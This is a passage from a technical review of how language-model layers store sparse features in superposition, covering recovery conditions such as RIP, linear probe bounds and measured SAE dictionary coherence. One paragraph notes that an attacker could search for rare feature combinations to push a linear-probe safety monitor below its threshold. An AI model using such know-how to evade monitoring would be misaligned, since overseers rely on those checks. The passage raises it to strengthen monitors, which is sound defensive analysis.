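They also call sparse inference non-convex and NP-hard. Finding the code with the fewest active features is both, and learning A and z together is also non-convex. But with the dictionary fixed, the penalised problem they write down is the Lasso, which is convex, so the hard part is knowing whether its solution is the right code.

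They also raise a problem that no condition on A can solve. If a layer adds up the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", then a blue triangle with a red square gets the same activation vector as a blue square with a red triangle. Perfect recovery of the code would still leave the scene ambiguous, unless the layer also had features for the combinations.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

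Elhage and colleagues treat features that a layer stores linearly as linearly readable by the next layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two properties. Linear representation means that h = Az. Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a fixed probe vector b_i such that b_i · h is within ε of z_i for every k-sparse code z with values between −1 and 1.

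In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the cat probe is perpendicular to the happy direction and the happy probe is perpendicular to the cat direction, so both readings are exact. The error depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction. If B is the matrix with the probes as columns, the worst error for feature i is the sum of the k largest absolute entries in row i of BᵀA − I. We can compute this for any proposed set of probes, whereas the restricted eigenvalue constant κ is intractable in general.

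Garg and colleagues need a width that grows almost as fast as k² if linear probes must recover the features, but only the familiar width of order k log(m/k) if the decoder can be nonlinear. Linear accessibility is therefore a stronger hypothesis about a layer than linear representation with a nonlinear decoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the related point that a classification boundary can be linear in the features but not in the activations.

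Linear accessibility guarantees that basis pursuit works too. Suppose every probe errs by less than ½ on all allowed codes, and let v be a nonzero vector with Av = 0, scaled to be as large as possible while its entries stay between −1 and 1 and their absolute values sum to at most k. Every vector within these limits is a weighted average of allowed codes, so the probes, being linear, also err by less than ½ on v. They all output zero because Av = 0, so every entry of v is smaller than ½ in absolute value. The limit on the sum must therefore be what stops v from being scaled further, so the absolute values sum to exactly k. Those of any k entries sum to less than k/2, which is under half the total.

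If good linear probes existed for every feature and every allowed code, the dictionary would satisfy the null space property of order k, and basis pursuit would recover every k-sparse code exactly without a separate assumption about the dictionary. Probes that work for a few dozen labelled features on typical text are much weaker evidence, because the argument requires good probes for every feature and every sparse combination.

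### Lower RIP and the unique code

In later work, the same three researchers put a condition on A itself. Peng and colleagues postulate that h = Az exactly on every input, where z is nonnegative with at most k active features, and A has unit-length columns and satisfies

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse vector v,

for some fixed γ above zero. This is the lower RIP of order 2k, and it makes the code unique. Suppose that z and z′ are k-sparse and Az = Az′. Then z − z′ is 2k-sparse, so γ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖A(z − z′)‖ = 0, and z = z′.

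The postulate does not include a remainder w, but the proof extends to the case with one. If two k-sparse codes each fit h to within η, they differ by at most 2η/γ. A decoder that searched all supports for the best-fitting k-sparse code would therefore have an error of at most 2‖w‖/γ. The Lasso bound for the running example was about 5.2‖w‖/κ². If γ and κ are both ½, the bound is 4‖w‖ for the search and about 21‖w‖ for the Lasso.

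Searching every support isn't feasible, though, because 128 active features out of 131,072 give about e¹⁰¹⁰ supports to try, and the problem is NP-hard in general. The Lasso and basis pursuit avoid the search, but the lower RIP doesn't ensure that they find the code, as the example of five directions in four dimensions showed.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) gives separate conditions for a code to be unique and for an algorithm to find it. Each learned direction in these SAEs has nonzero entries in only D neurons. A set of features covers the most neurons when no two features share one, and τ is the largest fraction by which sharing reduces that number across all sets up to a given size. If the nonzero entries of each direction have equal size, every k-sparse code is unique when τ is below ½ for sets of up to 2k features. The guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit,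 which repeatedly adds the direction most correlated with the unexplained remainder and then refits, requires τ below 1/(2k + 1) for sets of up to k + 1 features.

The second condition cannot be met in the paper's main experiment, which has 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 64 active features, so the limit on τ is 1/129. Some features must share a neuron, and a pair that shares just one already has τ = 1/(2D), so D would have to be at least 65. Every set of 65 features would then have to cover more than 4,000 different neurons, but the layer has only 512. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorems as motivation for the architecture and says they don't certify the experiments.

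The lower RIP is also stronger than uniqueness requires when codes are nonnegative. With an antipodal pair, a₁ = −a₂, the condition fails even for k = 1, because A maps (1, 1) to zero. But (1, 1) is not the difference of two nonnegative codes with one active feature each, and those codes all have different activation vectors. In general, nonnegative codes with at most k active features are unique if A maps no nonzero vector with at most k positive and at most k negative entries to zero. A layer could therefore violate the postulate of Peng and colleagues and still have unique nonnegative codes.

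### What a restricted eigenvalue version would say

A version based on the cone condition would require that h = Az + w on every input, where z has at most k active features, and that A satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition for every support that occurs. The Lasso error bound from the previous section then applies if λ is large enough relative to w.

| Formulation | What it requires | What follows |
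|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Sparse codes and enough width | A limit on the number of recoverable features |
| Shi and colleagues | Overlapping directions and high R² for a chosen decoder | Accurate values on average over the inputs |
| Klindt and colleagues | A linear map and the random-matrix width bound | Recovery by sparse coding with high probability, if the map behaves like a random one |
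| Levine | RIP of order 2k with small distortion | Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code |
| Garg and colleagues | One accurate linear probe per feature | One inner product reads each value |
| Peng and colleagues | Lower RIP of order 2k | The k-sparse code is unique |
| Restricted eigenvalue version | A lower bound on the error cone | The Lasso's code is close to the true one |

If the cone condition holds for all supports of size k, it implies the lower RIP of order 2k with γ at least κ. For any 2k-sparse vector, let S be the positions of its k largest entries. The entries outside S have no more mass than those in S, so the vector lies in the error cone. The converse fails for the three directions at 120 degrees with k = 1, where the lower RIP holds with γ = 1/√2, or about 0.71, but κ is zero at cone factor 3.

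The cone condition tolerates some correlated directions, which is an advantage over RIP and coherence but not over the lower RIP. If two directions have inner product ρ, subtracting one from the other shows that neither γ nor κ can exceed √(1 − ρ), so a pair with inner product 0.9 limits both to 0.32.

Requiring the condition only for supports that occur is enough to ensure that different codes of real inputs give different activation vectors. Suppose two such codes give the same activation vector, and let z be the one with the larger sum of absolute values, or either one if the sums are equal. Moving from z to the other code doesn't increase that sum, so the difference lies in the error cone around z's support. The only vector in that cone that A maps to zero is the zero vector, so the two codes are equal.

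We could also start from a lower RIP and ask what else the Lasso needs. Take a vector δ in the error cone, sort its entries off the support by size, and cut them into blocks of M. Each entry in a block is no larger than the average in the block before it. All blocks after the first therefore have a combined length of at most ‖δ_off‖₁/√M, which is at most 3√(k/M)‖δ_S‖. If A stretches M-sparse vectors by at most a factor Φ and satisfies the lower RIP of order k + M with constant γ, the cone condition follows whenever

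γ > 3Φ√(k/M).

For unit-length directions, γ is at most 1 and Φ is at least 1, so M must exceed 9k. In the running example, this proof would require a limit on stretching as well as control over combinations of more than 1,280 features, compared with 256 for uniqueness. Other proofs may require less.

### "Superposition models" in statistics

Searching for "restricted eigenvalue" together with "superposition" leads to a different subject. In statistics, a superposition model is one whose unknown parameter is a sum of parts with different structures. The name has nothing to do with features outnumbering dimensions. In Gu and Banerjee (2017), in *High Dimensional Structured Superposition Models*, the model is

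y = X(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) + noise,

where θ₁ might be sparse and θ₂ might be a matrix of low rank, meaning that all its columns lie in a space of few dimensions. Each part has its own norm, which is small when the part has the expected structure.

Their estimator minimises the squared error while keeping each part's norm no larger than its true value, which the theorem assumes the analyst knows. This puts the error Δ_i of each part in a cone of its own. The restricted eigenvalue condition then becomes

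‖X(Δ₁ + … + Δ_N)‖/√n ≥ κ(‖Δ₁‖ + … + ‖Δ_N‖),

where n is the number of observations. With N = 1, this is the usual condition on a single cone. With several parts, the errors can cancel, because one part may absorb what another has lost.

To keep errors in different parts from canceling, Gu and Banerjee introduce structural coherence, which is unrelated to the coherence of a dictionary. It requires the length of the sum of the errors to be at least a fixed fraction of the sum of their lengths. For two parts, this holds unless an error in one part can point exactly opposite to an error in the other. If structural coherence holds and X has enough independent random rows with light tails, X satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition with high probability. No X can satisfy that condition without structural coherence. The final error bound depends on the size of the largest error cone, not on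 the cones' combined size.

This model could be useful for activations that aren't purely sparse. Suppose that besides its sparse features, a layer stores r quantities that are nonzero on every input, such as the position of the current word. As ordinary features, 100 such quantities would use up most of a limit of k = 128. We could instead write

h = Az + Uy + w,

where the r columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors and the entries of y can all be nonzero. The condition becomes ‖Aδ + Ue‖ ≥ κ(‖δ‖ + ‖e‖) for every δ in the error cone of the sparse part and every vector e.

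The worst-case e cancels all of Aδ except the component perpendicular to the columns of U. So if U is known, we can remove its subspace from h and from every feature direction, then apply the ordinary Lasso theorem to what remains. With r = 100, the running example would still have 3,996 dimensions. A more serious problem is that removing the subspace shortens feature directions that point into it. A direction with 90 percent of its squared length there shrinks to 0.32 of its original length. If we don't rescale the shortened columns, this multiplies the factor 1/κ² in the error bound by up to ten.

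If U is unknown, we can't identify it from a single activation vector, because an unrestricted dense part could account for all of h, but we might be able to identify it from many inputs together. Placing their activation vectors side by side gives a matrix that is the sum of A times a sparse matrix of codes, a low-rank matrix and a remainder. Gu and Banerjee's theorem covers sums of sparse and low-rank parts, but its probabilistic half again assumes a random X. The split can also be ambiguous, because a single feature that is active on every input contributes a rank-one matrix, which we can assign to either the sparse part or the dense part without changing the fit to the data.

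## Choosing how the features are read out

The number of features a layer of width d can hold is defined only once we fix the decoder, the set of codes it must handle and the error we allow.

In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, two rare features are stored in one dimension as opposite directions. A ReLU decoder explains nearly all the variance of both features, while the best linear decoder explains exactly half, however rare they are. No decoder can recover both features correctly on every input, because they cancel when both are active.

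The figure of one half is a case of a general limit. Shi and colleagues show that when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear readout explains at most a fraction d/m of the variance on average. In the running example (d = 4,096, m = 131,072, k = 128) that is 1/32, or about 3 percent. The fraction is this low mostly because squared error adds up small misreadings of more than 130,000 inactive features. A threshold can remove most of those misreadings, and the calculations below suggest that thresholded inner products can still find most of the active features.

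### Solving for the code

Basis pursuit needs the smallest width of the decoders considered here. With a Gaussian dictionary A, a width d of order k log(m/k) is enough, because the restricted isometry property then holds with high probability. This follows from a union bound over supports. For any fixed set of 2k columns, the probability that A badly distorts the length of some combination of them falls exponentially in d, and there are roughly exp(2k log(m/k)) such sets. Once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k), the failure probabilities sum to less than 1, so a single matrix works for all supports.

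Vompa (2026) notes in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that the same order is necessary if recovery must remain stable when the code is only approximately sparse. A layer that didn't have to store its features as a sum of directions could use less, by listing the k active features and their values in about 2k numbers. But a small error in a listed index would swap one feature for an unrelated one, whereas a small error in Az shifts the feature values slightly.

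### One fixed probe per feature

Linear accessibility requires a fixed probe b_i to read z_i to within ε on every k-sparse code. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log m is sufficient for this, and that a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

The proof of the upper bound sets every entry of A to 1/√d or −1/√d at random and uses the feature directions themselves as probes. The inner product of two columns is then an average of d random signs, and it exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Summing this probability over all pairs shows that a matrix with every overlap below μ exists once d is about 4 ln(m)/μ². A reading picks up interference from at most k active features, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε and gives a width of about 4k² ln(m)/ε².

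Could a cleverer arrangement avoid the k²? The lower bound rules this out, even when the probes differ from the feature directions. Put all the inner products b_i · a_j into an m-by-m matrix M = BᵀA, whose rank is at most d. The proof then has four steps:

1. Each diagonal entry of M is within ε of 1, because a feature that is active alone must give the right reading.
2. No row can have 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them would share a sign, and activating those k features at value 1 would push the reading off by more than ε.
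3. A theorem by Alon says that an n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below η has rank at least of order log n/(η² log(1/η)). With η = ε/k, this is of order (k²/log k) log n. If d is smaller than that, every group of n = m/(4k + 1) features must contain a pair with an entry above ε/k.
4. Draw a graph that joins every such pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of edges in a graph where every group of n points contains an edge. Here that number is large enough to give some row 2k large entries, which contradicts step 2.

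The argument has to use M rather than the overlaps between feature directions, because linear probes can read features even when their directions are nearly parallel. Garg and colleagues construct an example from nearly perpendicular vectors c_i, a* and b*, with feature directions a_i = c_i + λa* and probes b_i = c_i + λb*. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature direction. But b_i · a_i is still close to 1, and b_i · a_j is close to 0 for every other feature. The required width is still of order k² log m, although the constant in the proof grows by a factor of 256. If we rescale the feature directions to unit length, the probes have length 10, so they can magnify the unexplained remainder tenfold.

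The lower bound requires ε > √5 k^(3/2)/√m. At ε = ½, the running example meets this condition only with 18 or fewer active features. Garg and colleagues don't consider this restriction very important because they have in mind a k of about log m, which is around 12 here, but the example's k is ten times that.

A simpler argument covers larger k and gives numerical bounds. We can rescale the probes so that b_i · a_i = 1. M then has trace m and rank at most d. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) concludes from this that the root mean square of M's off-diagonal entries is at least the Welch–Rankin bound, which is 0.0154 in the running example. For some probe, the absolute values of the k − 1 largest off-diagonal entries therefore sum to at least 0.0154(k − 1).

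One input can have feature i off and those of the k − 1 features with positive entries active. Another can have feature i on and those with negative entries active. If the absolute values of the k − 1 entries sum to 1 or more, the reading on the first input is at least as high as on the second, so no threshold can separate them. The sum passes 1 at 67 active features. With 128 active features, no dictionary of this size has probes that detect every feature on every sparse input, whatever directions training produces.

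### Adding a bias and a ReLU

A neuron in the next layer adds a bias to an inner product and applies a nonlinearity. These additions made a large difference in the one-dimensional example, but they make almost none when features must be detected on every sparse input. Suppose σ is an increasing function and σ(b_i · h + c_i) is positive exactly when feature i is active. Then every input with the feature gives a larger inner product b_i · h than every input without it, so a threshold on the inner product alone would detect the feature. Garg and colleagues prove that such thresholds need a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), even when features only take the values 0 and 1.

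The ReLU helps in the one-dimensional example by setting negative readings of inactive features to zero, but it can't reverse the order of two readings.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout ReLU(Aᵀh + b) on codes of zeros and ones, and count it as successful when the output is nonzero exactly on the active features. They find an exact test for whether some bias makes the readout succeed on every code with at most k active features. The test uses only the inner products between pairs of feature directions. For each feature, it adds the k largest positive inner products with other directions to the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones. If the directions have unit length, a suitable bias exists if and only if this total is below 1 for every feature. Positive inner products can raise an inactive feature's reading and negative ones can lower an active feature's reading, so the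 total must stay below 1 to leave a gap between the two.

The test is easy to apply to an equiangular tight frame, a set of directions whose overlaps all have the smallest size possible. If that size is μ, the total is at most (2k − 1)μ, so the readout works for up to about 1/(2μ) active features, which is of order √d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this limit is exact once m exceeds d + 1, because at least one direction has enough overlaps of each sign for the total to reach (2k − 1)μ. For Gaussian directions, they guarantee that the readout works for up to order √(d/log m) active features, with an upper limit of order √d.

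The test assumes that the probes are the feature directions. Borobia and colleagues show that if we allow any probe and any threshold, one linear programme per feature gives the largest number of active features at which detection can still work. When detection fails, the programme also gives a proof that anyone can check, consisting of two equal weighted averages, one of activation vectors with the feature and one of activation vectors without it. In the running example, each programme would have about 262,000 variables and 4,096 equations, so solving one for each of the 131,072 features would take a lot of computation. The analysis also makes sense only if active values have a minimum size, since a barely active feature looks like an inactive one.

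Borobia and colleagues applied a sufficient test for failure that takes less compute to 40 matrices from released models: 24 SAE dictionaries and 16 MLP output weight matrices. In every matrix, no probe and threshold can read some feature once enough features are active, with the number ranging from 13 to 45 across matrices. A random dictionary of the same shape reaches this point with 4 to 40 more active features. Borobia and colleagues stress that these are worst cases over both features and inputs, so one badly placed feature and one unlucky combination of active features are enough for a matrix to fail.

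### Promises about typical inputs

The k² arises because the guarantee must hold for every set of k active features. In a random dictionary, a typical overlap between two directions is about 1/√d in absolute value. An adversary who knows the dictionary can pick k features whose overlaps with one probe all have the same sign, so the interference grows like k/√d. If the active features are chosen independently of the dictionary, the signs mostly cancel and the interference is only about √(k/d).

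Vompa turns this into a guarantee. Fix a support of k features, then draw every feature direction uniformly from the unit sphere, and let the feature values follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on the directions. The chance that the interference on one reading reaches ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Summing over m readings instead of all possible supports shows that without noise, every reading is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

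d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For fixed ε and δ, the required width is therefore of order k log m. When there is noise, Vompa reserves a fraction α of the permitted error for it, which multiplies the number of active features the bound allows by (1 − α)². In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, a Gaussian approximation of the interference predicted the observed failure rate well when failures were rare. The simulations also used random directions, so they test the arithmetic but not whether the assumption of random directions holds for trained networks.

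The probability in this theorem is partly over dictionaries, so the theorem requires the supports to be independent of the dictionary, as does the fixed-code result for basis pursuit. If they are independent, an average failure rate of 1 percent over dictionaries and inputs means that at most 10 percent of dictionaries fail on more than 10 percent of inputs.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the dictionary fixed and randomise only the code. Each feature is active independently with the same probability, and the bias subtracts half the squared length of the feature direction plus the average interference. The ReLU readout then finds the exact support with high probability when up to order d/log m features are active, provided the directions are spread evenly enough and their coherence is well below 1/log m. This form of the guarantee is more useful for a trained layer because we can check the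 requirements on the layer's actual dictionary.

For random directions there is even a sharp answer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, consider a Gaussian dictionary, a uniformly random set of k active features, all at value 1, and a threshold on each a_i · h. As k and m/k grow, the readout gets every feature right once the width exceeds

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

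Below this width, the expected number of errors grows without limit for every probe that depends only on its own feature's direction. One of the two square roots is how far the lowest reading among the active features falls, and the other is how far the highest reading among the inactive features rises, both in units of the typical interference. The threshold has to fit between these two readings.

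When k is much smaller than m, the formula approaches 2k ln m, and so do the widths that Li and colleagues quote for the Lasso and basis pursuit on typical codes. So in that regime, with random inputs and random directions, solving an optimisation problem reduces the required width by at most a constant factor. The gap between k and k² appears only when recovery must work for every input.

### The running example

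The layer in the running example has 4,096 dimensions, and about 1,935 are enough for basis pursuit to recover one fixed code with a Gaussian dictionary, as calculated earlier. For noiseless probes with a permitted error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.01, Vompa's bound becomes d ≥ 8k ln(200m) ≈ 137k. This is about 17,500 dimensions at k = 128, and a width of 4,096 covers only 29 active features.

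The table shows how many active features each guarantee allows at width 4,096. For basis pursuit, it includes the extra width needed to bring the failure rate down to 1 percent.

| Readout | Codes and directions | Width needed | Active features at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | One fixed code, Gaussian directions | 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4, plus a margin | About 270 |
| Thresholded inner product (Li and colleagues) | Random support, Gaussian directions | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))² | 68 |
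| ReLU readout (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Every support, equiangular tight frame | About (2k − 1)² | 33 |
| Inner product, error below ½ (Vompa) | One fixed support, random directions | 8k ln(200m) | 29 |
| Inner product, error below ½ (Garg and colleagues) | Every code, random signs | 16k² ln m | 4 |

The figures of 1,935 and 29 come from sufficient conditions, so a layer can violate those conditions and still work. The figure of 68 is closer to a true limit for random directions, but it comes from a formula for very large k and m. A Gaussian estimate suggests that at this size, a well-chosen threshold would exactly recover about four in five random supports of 68 features.

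The figure of 33 is hypothetical because the equiangular tight frame it requires cannot exist. By a classical result that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, 1/μ must be an odd integer unless m is d + 1 or 2d, and here it would be 65.02. Their guarantee for Gaussian directions covers only 3 active features. Their theorem for random supports gives no guarantee for a random dictionary of this size at a failure rate of 1 percent, because it requires a coherence below 0.044 and random directions have a coherence of about 0.10. Even at the lowest possible coherence, it would cover about 19 active features on average.

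The permitted error matters as much as the readout. Halving it to 0.25 reduces the number of active features the bound covers for Vompa from 29 to 7. If we keep it at 0.5 but reserve a fifth of it for noise, the bound covers 19. A wide range of feature values reduces the number further. To tell a feature with value 0.2 from an inactive one by a threshold, we would want errors below 0.1, and the bound then covers only one active feature. The size of the values doesn't affect noiseless basis pursuit.

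Inner products can still be useful at k = 128 if a few mistakes are acceptable. Li and colleagues' formula gives about 8,130 dimensions for getting every feature right, twice what the layer has. With random directions and all active values equal to 1, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 would flag nearly all the active features, along with roughly 300 inactive ones. Raising it to 0.75 would flag only one or two inactive features but miss about ten of the 128 active ones. For many purposes that is a good readout, even though it fails every guarantee in the table except basis pursuit's and explains little variance before the threshold is applied.

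### Which promise suits a network

The next layer reads h with inner products followed by a nonlinearity. The basis pursuit bound therefore describes what an analyst with the dictionary could recover, and may be a poor guide to what the network can use in one step. A feature could be present in h and recoverable by optimisation even though no neuron in the next layer can read it. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues warn against concluding that a feature is absent because a linear probe fails to find it. The encoder of a standard SAE reads h in much the same way as the next layer.

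A network with many layers can read out features in several steps. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoders, where each step subtracts the interference caused by the features found so far. The linear bounds therefore don't limit the whole network, but we don't know whether trained language models decode this way.

The next layer also doesn't need all 131,072 readings, because, as Garg and colleagues point out, a layer has only as many probes as neurons. Reducing the number of readings helps only a little, since it enters Vompa's bound through a logarithm. With 16,384 probes instead of 131,072, the bound rises from 29 active features to 34. Tilting the probes away from the feature directions also helps little if those directions are random. By Borobia and colleagues' bound, it can reduce the mean squared interference by at most about 3 percent. Tilting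 could help much more if the directions are systematically correlated, as in the λ = 3 construction.

Training a network to do well on average does little to make it handle every sparse combination of features. In a random dictionary of this size, the 128 directions that overlap most with a given probe would together produce a reading of about 6.8 for an absent feature, whereas a typical input produces one within 0.2 of zero. A random support would almost never give a reading that large. A typical-case guarantee for inner products therefore seems the right one to aim for, at least for the layer's ordinary behaviour.

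But the features active on a typical input are not a random set. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and may have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. On "Christmas in July", the same overlap would make the layer partly read "December" even though it is absent. If we have an estimated dictionary and codes from real inputs, it is better to calculate b_i · h − z_i on those inputs than to rely on a theorem that assumes independent features. The result is only as accurate as the estimated codes, but it includes the correlations in the data.

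The worst-case bounds matter when someone chooses inputs to cause errors. If a monitor uses a linear probe to detect a dangerous property, an attacker can search for a rare combination of features that pushes the reading below the threshold, and a low failure rate on ordinary text gives no protection against that. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' test is a reasonable place to start. If the monitor tracks only one feature, it is enough to add up that feature's overlaps with the rest of the dictionary.

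## Checking the feature directions

Evidence about feature directions comes from small networks whose features researchers chose, and from the dictionaries that SAEs learn from real activations. We check the assumptions on A against this evidence, from strongest to weakest.

### Random and independent directions

The widths quoted for compressed sensing are for a random A. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) examines the directions that training produces when features have realistic correlations. The toy model's autoencoder was trained to compress lists of zeros and ones recording which of 10,000 frequent words occur in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text. Each word is a feature, so the true features are known. With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words such as verbs, proper names or sports terms formed clusters. The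 clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle when projected onto their two main axes.

The clusters form because interference can help reconstruct words, as when "December" helps to rebuild "Christmas". If the covariance matrix of the words has rank no greater than the width, the best linear autoencoder makes WᵀW a projection P that reproduces every input exactly, once we subtract the averages. The interference on word i then equals (1 − P_ii) times the word's own value, which is the part that the word's own contribution leaves out. The squared weights in this arrangement sum to the width, 200, compared with about 10,000 when each word has its own unit-length direction and a ReLU filters the interference. Real text only roughly satisfies the rank condition,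 so the network still needs the ReLU to filter the remaining interference.

Dictionaries from real models aren't random either. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) compares an SAE dictionary for the image model DINOv2 with a random dictionary and with one whose largest overlap is close to the minimum possible. The learned dictionary has more large overlaps than both, and its directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions. A few pairs of features are nearly antipodal, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. How often two features are active together predicts their similarity only weakly (r = 0.28). Even this correlation may be an artefact, since any method that reconstructs activations linearly tends to produce a positive one. The mechanism in the word experiment may therefore explain less about a real model than about the toy one.

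In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why features overlap. The first is incidental interference, in which unrelated features that rarely occur together may share dimensions to save space. The second is structural interference, in which features share a subspace because the relations between them matter. For example, language models place the days of the week in order on a circle.

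Structural interference arguably lies outside the superposition hypothesis, which explains overlap by a lack of room. If we moved the seven days of the week to random, nearly perpendicular directions, the layer would lose the information about their order. If a lack of room fully explained the overlap, it wouldn't matter which features overlapped, and the positions of the directions would look like noise once we had listed the features.

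This is a good argument against treating a list of features as a complete description of a layer. It is a weaker argument against the recovery theorems because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a learned dictionary may have the property a theorem needs without being random. But we can no longer assume that property from the size of the matrix. The theorems on correlated designs don't change this, since they still assume independent neurons.

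### Near-orthogonality and coherence

"Nearly orthogonal" can describe the typical pair of directions or the worst one. It often fits the typical pair. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that the overlaps in standard SAEs trained on vision models peak sharply at zero. However, a histogram can peak at zero even when thousands of pairs are nearly parallel. A dictionary of 131,072 directions has 8.6 billion pairs, so if one pair in a million were nearly parallel, it would contain more than 8,000 such pairs.

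Coherence describes the worst pair, and there is a limit to how small it can be. The matrix AᵀA has trace m and at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so the squares of its eigenvalues sum to at least m²/d. That sum also equals the sum of all squared inner products between columns, of which m are the ones on the diagonal. The average squared overlap between different directions is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the coherence μ can't be smaller than its square root:

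μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

This is the Welch–Rankin bound from earlier, often called the Welch bound. In the running example (d = 4,096, m = 131,072, k = 128), it is 0.0154. For very large dictionaries it approaches 1/√d, which is 0.0156 here; *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the bound in this form. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) also gives Welch bounds for higher powers of the overlaps, but at this width the bound on fourth powers adds nothing until m exceeds about 8.4 million.

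The classical coherence test guarantees that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To see why, take any nonzero v with Av = 0. Taking the inner product of Av with a_i gives v_i = −Σ_{j≠i} (a_i · a_j)v_j, so |v_i| is at most μ(‖v‖₁ − |v_i|), which rearranges to |v_i| ≤ μ‖v‖₁/(1 + μ). When k is below the threshold, the absolute values of any k entries therefore sum to less than half of ‖v‖₁, which is the null space property.

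When μ equals the Welch bound, the threshold is 33.01, so the test can certify at most 33 active features, however training arranges the directions. A guarantee for k = 128 needs a different condition. Shi and colleagues note that coherence tests of this kind can certify only on the order of √d active features, while restricted isometry can certify more.

Measured coherence is far above the Welch bound. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B with the same width and dictionary size as the running example. They compared TopK with their own design, the adaptive elastic net (AEN), which penalises feature values instead of keeping a fixed number of them. They define a direction's nearest-neighbour coherence as its largest absolute inner product with any other direction. The last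 row of the table is a calculation for random directions.

| Dictionary | Active features | Features that never fire | Median coherence | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| TopK | 64 | 80% | 0.097 | 0.360 | 1.000 |
| TopK | 128 | 80% | 0.100 | 0.438 | 1.000 |
| AEN | 35 | 55% | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.585 |
| AEN | 69 | 45% | 0.093 | 0.182 | 0.862 |
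| AEN | 126 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.218 | 0.989 |
| Random directions | – | – | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.10 |

The classical test guarantees recovery of at most one active feature at a time for each of the six trained dictionaries. The random-support theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues doesn't apply because it requires a coherence below 0.044 for dictionaries of this size.

The medians look close to random, but with 80 percent of features dead, the median direction probably belongs to a dead feature. A TopK SAE doesn't train the direction of a feature that never fires, so that direction stays near its random starting point. Chaudhry and colleagues also left out the auxiliary loss that usually keeps features alive, so TopK SAEs in normal use may look better. Because the measure takes absolute values, a coherence of 1.000 could come from two copies of a direction or from an antipodal pair, which have different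 consequences for nonnegative codes.

The results depend on the training method as well as the network. AEN has a lower 90th percentile than TopK on Llama, but a higher one (0.63 against 0.33) on the much smaller Pythia 70M with about 32 active features. Chaudhry and colleagues count the lower value as better for Llama and the higher as better for Pythia, so this percentile is hard to treat as a measure of quality.

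The maximum overlap depends only on the pair of directions that overlap most. According to *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (2012), it can mislead when most overlaps are small. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a cumulative version, which adds up each direction's r largest overlaps and takes the largest sum. This is less crude because it doesn't assume that every overlap is as large as the largest. But a single pair of nearly identical directions still makes the sum too large to be useful, and the Welch bound still limits the test to 33 active features.

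The same work also measures cumulative coherence among only the directions that the SAE selects for an input. This is closer to what recovery needs, but still not enough. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues for SAEs that select directions one at a time, subtracting each from what remains, and observes that such a dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they are not active together. The active directions are then easy to separate from each other. But if only one of two aligned features is active, a decoder still has to identify which one, and that depends on the inactive feature's direction, which the measure excludes.

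### Restricted isometry on supports that occur

The restricted isometry property (RIP) covers this case, because it also limits how much A can shrink the difference between two codes.

Most of the dictionaries in the table fail the full RIP condition. For two unit directions with inner product ρ, the code (1, −1) has squared length 2, but A maps it to a vector of squared length 2 − 2ρ, so the distortion is at least |ρ|. The sharp RIP theorem allows a distortion of up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a single pair with |ρ| above that value violates its condition. Only the AEN dictionary with 35 active features passes this test, which is much weaker than RIP.

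*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires the RIP only on supports that arise from pairs of real inputs. Let S be the union of the supports of two codes drawn independently from the distribution of real inputs. The paper's approximate RIP at level δ holds if, for almost every such S, A changes the squared length of every vector supported on S by a fraction of at most δ. For a single S, we can check this exactly by computing the eigenvalues of G, the matrix of inner products between the directions in S, and confirming that they all lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

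For training and measurement, Nelson and colleagues use the average squared deviation of the eigenvalues λ_i from 1,

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_i (λ_i − 1)² = tr(G²)/|S| − 1.

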